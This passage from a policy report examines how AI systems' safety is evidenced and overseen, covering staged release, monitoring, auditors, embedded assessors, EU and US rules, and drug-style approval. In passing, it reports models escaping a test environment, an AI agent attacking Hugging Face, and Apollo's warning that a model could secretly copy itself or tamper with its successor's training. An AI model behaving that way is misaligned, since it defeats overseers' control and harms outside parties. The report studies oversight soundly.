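| Users | Tasks in two weeks | Rarest harm with a 95% chance of appearing | Harms in two weeks if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
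| 100 | 28,000 | 1 in 9,300 tasks | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 million | 1 in 930,000 | 280 |
| 1 million | 280 million | 1 in 93 million | 28,000 |

A developer that began with 100 users would probably discover the fault after one to three harmful tasks, whereas beginning with a million users would lead to about 2,000 harmful tasks on the first day. The larger stages are still useful because they reveal faults that are too rare to find in the smaller ones.

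Staged release helps most when the problem is too few trials. It helps with distribution shift only if the first users resemble the later ones, and they often don't. An agent's first customers may be programmers who notice its mistakes, and later ones may be accountants who assume it is right. Small stages can also miss interactions between agents. A hundred AI travel agents will rarely compete for the same hotel room, but a million might all try to rebook at once when a storm closes an airport.

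Running the software silently, so that it makes predictions but nobody acts on them, carries even less risk. After the four American health systems switched to Epic's new sepsis model, they kept the old one running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. A taxi company could similarly record what new software would have done while the old software drives. Silent running reveals distribution shift, but not how people respond to the software. For example, it can't show whether radiologists would rely too much on its suggestions, because they never see them.

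### What monitoring catches too late

Monitoring a system in use continues the comparison after general release. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats it as one of three kinds of oversight, alongside audits before deployment and investigations after an incident. Monitoring can detect a slow decline, a new kind of user or an interaction that no one thought to test.

Monitoring a system in use works only if somebody finds out what the right answer was. A driverless taxi records a collision at once, but hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for about three years before the Michigan researchers published their check. The software can also distort the records used to judge it. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that researchers later use to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than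 it is. In their study the number of sepsis cases stayed close to its earlier level, so the effect was probably small. A hospital could test for this effect by withholding some alerts at random, but it would need a good reason to think this was safe for patients.

Monitoring is too slow for harms that appear late or can't be undone, such as missed cancers, the release of a pathogen or faults in a model that people have already downloaded. Evidence gathered before deployment is therefore worth having for these harms, even if it predicts behaviour in use imperfectly.

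### A study that could settle the question

Nobody has yet compared test results with later incidents across a large number of AI systems. For medical devices, researchers could record each product's test results at authorisation, then count serious incidents over several years, using the same method for every product and adjusting for how much hospitals used it. If 4% of devices with good results and 8% of those with poor results later had a serious incident, the researchers would need about 550 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FDA authorised 794 AI devices from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, it would take a little over four years to enrol the 1,100 devices needed.

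It is hard to tell whether tests before deployment predict behaviour in use, mainly because regulators and companies keep many of the worst products off the market. If a test stopped every dangerous device, researchers could study only safe ones in use, and the test scores would appear to predict nothing. Researchers could reduce this problem by running the rejected products without using their outputs in patients' care, then comparing those outputs with what happened to the patients.

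The same design would not work for leading general-purpose models because there are too few of them, but each has many behaviours to measure. Before a release, the developer could publish the expected rates of 50 harmful behaviours, such as sending private data to the wrong person, with a 95% interval for each. After six months of monitored use, it would publish the observed rates. If the forecasts were sound, only two or three of the 50 should fall outside their intervals. The developer would have to look equally hard for each behaviour in tests and in use, or a low rate in use might only mean that it had missed incidents.

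If most of the forecasts held, regulators could reasonably rely on tests and allow faster expansion after a pass. If the actual rates were often several times higher than forecast, a pass would justify only a small first stage, and regulators would have to base permission to expand on results from use. The result may well differ between systems that read mammograms, whose inputs change slowly, and software agents, which may recognise when they are being tested and may work alongside thousands of other agents.

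## Who should produce, check and judge the evidence

A developer that forecast its agent's failures and then counted them would be assessing its own work. It has to produce most of the evidence, because it has the model and the records, but someone else can check the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. The developer can declare its own product safe, hire a private auditor, let outside assessors work inside the company, or apply to a public regulator for approval.

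| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Expertise | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own declaration | None | Complete | Highest for its own product | Days or weeks | Low |
| Private auditor | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Documents and agreed tests | Good on procedures, uneven on AI | Weeks or months | Moderate |
| Embedded outside assessor | Depends on the terms | Internal models and records, within agreed limits | High, but few people have it | Can work alongside development | High |
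| Public regulator | Strongest in law, though companies can lobby | Whatever the law can compel | Strong for medicines and aircraft, thin for AI | Months or years | High, including the cost of delay |

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed, but a government could copy the whole package for AI auditors.

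An auditor also needs a claim specific enough to check. Cotra's personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that AI companies' statements about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outsiders to produce new evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. Her argument applies less to AI mammogram readers and driverless taxis, whose makers can state an error rate that an auditor can measure.

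### Two cases of missing evidence

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a company checking its own product on a regulator's behalf. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design for the agency while Boeing pays their salaries. American airlines became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated such work, so delegation alone doesn't explain the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

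The larger problem was that important information never reached the people who needed it. Boeing first designed MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. A House committee reported the same year that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

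When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who may act on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played them a video, but did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had intended the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had interfered with playback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it saw only the part before the dragging and learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

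Cruise paid about $2.1 million in federal and state penalties, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion that its owner, General Motors, spent on it. Losing its California permits hurt it far more. A regulator that relies on developers' evidence therefore needs the power to withdraw permission when that evidence is misleading. It should ask for complete recordings and test logs as well as a summary, and for notice of any design change that affects an assumption in the safety analysis.

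### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but the provider often carries it out itself. The Act lists high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. For nearly all of these, the provider checks its own quality procedures and technical documents, signs a declaration and registers the system. Authorities can ask for the documents later. The main exception to self-assessment is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless they have fully applied recognised standards.

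The Act's preamble explains that lawmakers limited the role of professional certifiers, at least at first, because certifiers have little experience with AI outside product safety. This worry is reasonable, since a bad outside assessment may be worse than an honest internal one. But the Act therefore relies on self-assessment for many decisions where the people affected are least likely to notice an error, since a rejected applicant, for example, rarely learns how the software ranked her.

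The three example systems in this report would go through different procedures. The mammogram reader must be assessed by a notified body under medical device law. The driverless taxi needs approval under vehicle law, and most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly. The software agent needs no conformity assessment for booking travel, but a provider that sold it for ranking job applicants would have to carry one out.

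None of these AI Act duties applies yet. They were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products that already need approval under other laws. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

### Duties to publish and duties to prove safety

Most current rules for the leading general-purpose models are closer to duties to publish than to duties to prove safety. A developer can satisfy a duty to publish by honestly describing what it did, even if it did little. Under a duty to prove safety, it has to meet a standard before it may proceed.

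California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers choose their own risk limits, so one with lax limits may comply fully. Publication is still useful because a company that breaks its published commitments breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies covered.

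The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives providers a way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. Providers of the most capable models commit to assessing severe risks, deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, and not going ahead with a model that exceeds that level. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test it. The provider still sets the level of acceptable risk and doesn't need the AI Office's permission to go ahead.

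*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has had the power to restrict, withdraw or recall such models since August 2026. The Commission began by asking more than 30 providers for information, including about security and outside testing. It has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The AI Office can only judge incidents it knows about, so a missing report is as serious a problem for it as Cruise's omission was for California.

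In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December.

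| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

A company could meet the deadline for auditors just by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The minimum standards are internal to each company, so the six companies may have six different minimums. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter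 qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. The word "auditor" is also used loosely. METR is now one of the best-known evaluators, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it once denied having claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

| Rule | Main duty | Who decides before release | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Meet the Act's requirements | The provider for most listed uses, a notified body for most medical software | Fine the provider or withdraw the system, once the duties apply |
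| EU Code of Practice | Assess and limit severe risks, and report on them | The provider | Demand information, test the model, restrict or recall it |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer | Seek penalties in court |
| White House Accord | Set up teams, audits and controls | The developer | Nothing under the accord itself |

Some developers want stricter rules. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory federal requirements for the few laboratories with the most capable systems, including common tests and independent assessments. OpenAI also backed two California bills that would set up a process for recognising qualified assessors and require AI auditors to register and be independent. It had not previously supported all the bills it endorsed that day, and it attributed the change to the recent jump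 in capabilities. Large companies can afford audits more easily than new competitors can, but Lehane's proposal would exempt small developers.

### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside a company and see material that outsiders normally can't. METR tried a limited version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

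In October, Anthropic gave six staff at METR, an independent evaluator, "employee-like" access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise in testing leading models and to own no shares in the company. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove confidential details from them.

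METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company that controlled its assessor would probably not have let it say so. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra would want readers to be able to check whether that evidence supports the conclusions, but they can know only that it existed and that METR relied on it.

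OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
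| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitoring planned | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

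Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will stay for six weeks and, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, can read the models' unedited written reasoning, records of past training and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may disclose whether the removals affected its conclusions.

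NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that this is much less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Access to those messages might have helped an assessor notice the warning signs that OpenAI's leaders missed before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

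Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers Goodfire's role close to contract work. This distinction matters when counting outside assessors, because a company may benefit a lot from outside help with its research without giving the public any independent evidence.

The power to stop a release remains with the companies. OpenAI used this power in September, when it withheld a new model because the model had not met the company's safety threshold. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called this great news but said that such choices should not depend solely on a voluntary process. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt releases. An assessor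 can therefore report to people with the power to act, but those people belong to the organisation being assessed.

Few people are qualified to be embedded assessors. If each of the six companies in the White House Accord hosted four teams of six, they would need 144 assessors. The companies also compete to hire the same people. Embedded assessment may therefore suit a handful of leading developers but not the thousands of companies that build products on their models.

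### Approval on the model of drug regulation

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent that killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested whether the mixture was toxic, and no law required it to. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it also required them to show that the drugs worked. Some people want a similar system for the most capable AI models.

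Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under this system, a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments, and the government decides whether to grant a licence based partly or wholly on the results. Its main attraction is that companies must produce evidence they might otherwise never collect. Approval also lets a doctor prescribe a new drug without reading every trial, whereas a small business choosing a software agent has little to go on except the seller's claims.

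In the United States, a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. The trials then grow from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands, much like a staged release. The US government introduced a 30-day review for advanced AI models in June 2026, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and that the government cannot block a launch.

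Carpenter and Ezell argue that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly. One of their four reasons is that the product is hard to define. Every pill in a batch has the same ingredients, but customers fine-tune a model, connect it to tools and give it new instructions. A regulator could respond by approving a model together with its permissions and a plan for changes. That would work for an agent limited to travel bookings, but less well for a model that people can download and alter.

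Another difficulty is deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can count heart attacks because doctors know to look for them, while an AI model may cause a kind of harm that nobody has thought to measure. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem. Some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a drug, and the FDA can then withdraw it. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for small trials and continued monitoring. It is a reason against approval only if approval leads people to think the danger has passed.

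A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, but an AI agent may attack a company that never agreed to the experiment, as happened to Hugging Face. This weakens the comparison with clinical trials, whose volunteers accept a risk, and strengthens the case for controlling the experiments themselves, as in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

Many organisations share the work of building and deploying an AI system. One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third gives it access to patients' records. An approval granted to the first can't cover what the third does. In England, the maker of health software and the hospital that uses it each write a safety case. Companies could divide responsibility for AI safety evidence in a similar way, though a long chain of them would need more paperwork.

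Review could also take too long. The FDA typically takes about a year to review a new drug, and an AI developer may replace a model sooner than that. Reviewers could start during development, as embedded assessors do, and spend less time on later versions of a model they already know. But officials tend to get more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, so they may demand too much evidence. The agency would also have to be trustworthy, and Vinh Nguyen observed in a Lawfare podcast that none of the institutional models under discussion specified what would make a new body credible, legitimate and independent.

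Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods first. This seems right for general-purpose models, because regulators would not yet know which experiments to require. Regulators need not wait to act on driverless taxis or AI that reads mammograms, because they already have suitable measures for these systems and, in many places, the power to refuse approval.

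### When the evidence should be due

An approval system must also specify when a company needs approval. Product law usually requires it before the first sale, which works when a product can do little harm inside the factory. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice) that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Meanwhile, the model may write the company's code and have access to its servers.

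Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. It also warns that a model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company developing it, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it sells its expertise as an evaluator, but the incident supports its point about timing.

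Existing law only partly covers internal use. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Commission says that duties under the AI Act begin with a model's large pre-training run. But the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, quoted by Soares, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing, because the Act is built around placing products on the market.

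A sensible rule would require evidence before a system reaches the point where it could cause the harm in question. Training software to read mammograms endangers nobody, so its developer would have to provide little evidence until the software could affect a patient's care. A self-driving taxi company would have to provide evidence before its first test on a public road, even with a safety driver. A leading general-purpose model may reach that point during training if it can run commands on computers connected to the internet.

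| Before | What the developer could show |
|---|---|
| Large training run | That it can contain the model, protect it from theft and stop the run |
| Wider internal use | Tests of the model so far, limits on its access, and monitoring that staff will act on |
| Limited release | A safety case for the finished product and its first users |
| General release | Results from the limited release, compared with the forecasts |

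Nobody can prove before training how a model will behave afterwards, so the first row covers only containment. Critics may object that checks on internal work would slow research, including safety research. That delay is easier to justify for a few very large training runs than for every experiment in a university laboratory.

### Matching demands to the danger

The evidence required should depend on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, how much the system does alone and how quickly it changes. Averaging scores for these factors can hide a severe risk. On a scale of 1 to 5, a frozen model that works under constant supervision but could help someone make a pathogen might score 5 for severity and irreversibility and 1 for autonomy and speed of change. Its average of 3 would be the same as that of a shopping agent that sometimes buys the wrong shoes, which might score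 1, 1, 5 and 5.

It would be better to use the factors for separate decisions. Severity and reversibility could determine who judges the evidence and how early it is due. Autonomy could determine whether the developer must test the system acting alone or together with its supervisor. The rate of change could determine how often the developer must repeat the tests.

| System | Main concern | Who judges, and when | Evidence and repetition |
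|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that drafts emails for approval | Small, reversible mistakes | The developer, before release | Ordinary tests after each change |
| Agent that pays suppliers overnight | Large losses that may be hard to recover | An auditor the developer did not choose, before payments begin | Tests without supervision, proof of the payment limit, repeated checks as memory accumulates |
| Mammogram reader | Missed cancers that nobody can undo | An outside body or regulator, before use on patients | Trials with radiologists, and a change plan for retraining |
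| Driverless taxi | Deaths and injuries | A public regulator, before road tests and each expansion | A safety case, complete crash data and results for each major version |
| General-purpose model with dangerous hacking or biological abilities | Widespread harm that may be irreversible | Embedded assessors who report to a public body able to stop the work, from before internal use | Containment tests, broad safety tests after each change to the model, and monitoring |

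The last row describes something that does not yet exist. Current assessors have some of the access it calls for but cannot stop the work. The AI Office can restrict a model on the European market but may have no power over one still in testing.

A system can also move between rows. The email agent belongs in the second row from the day its owner lets it make payments.
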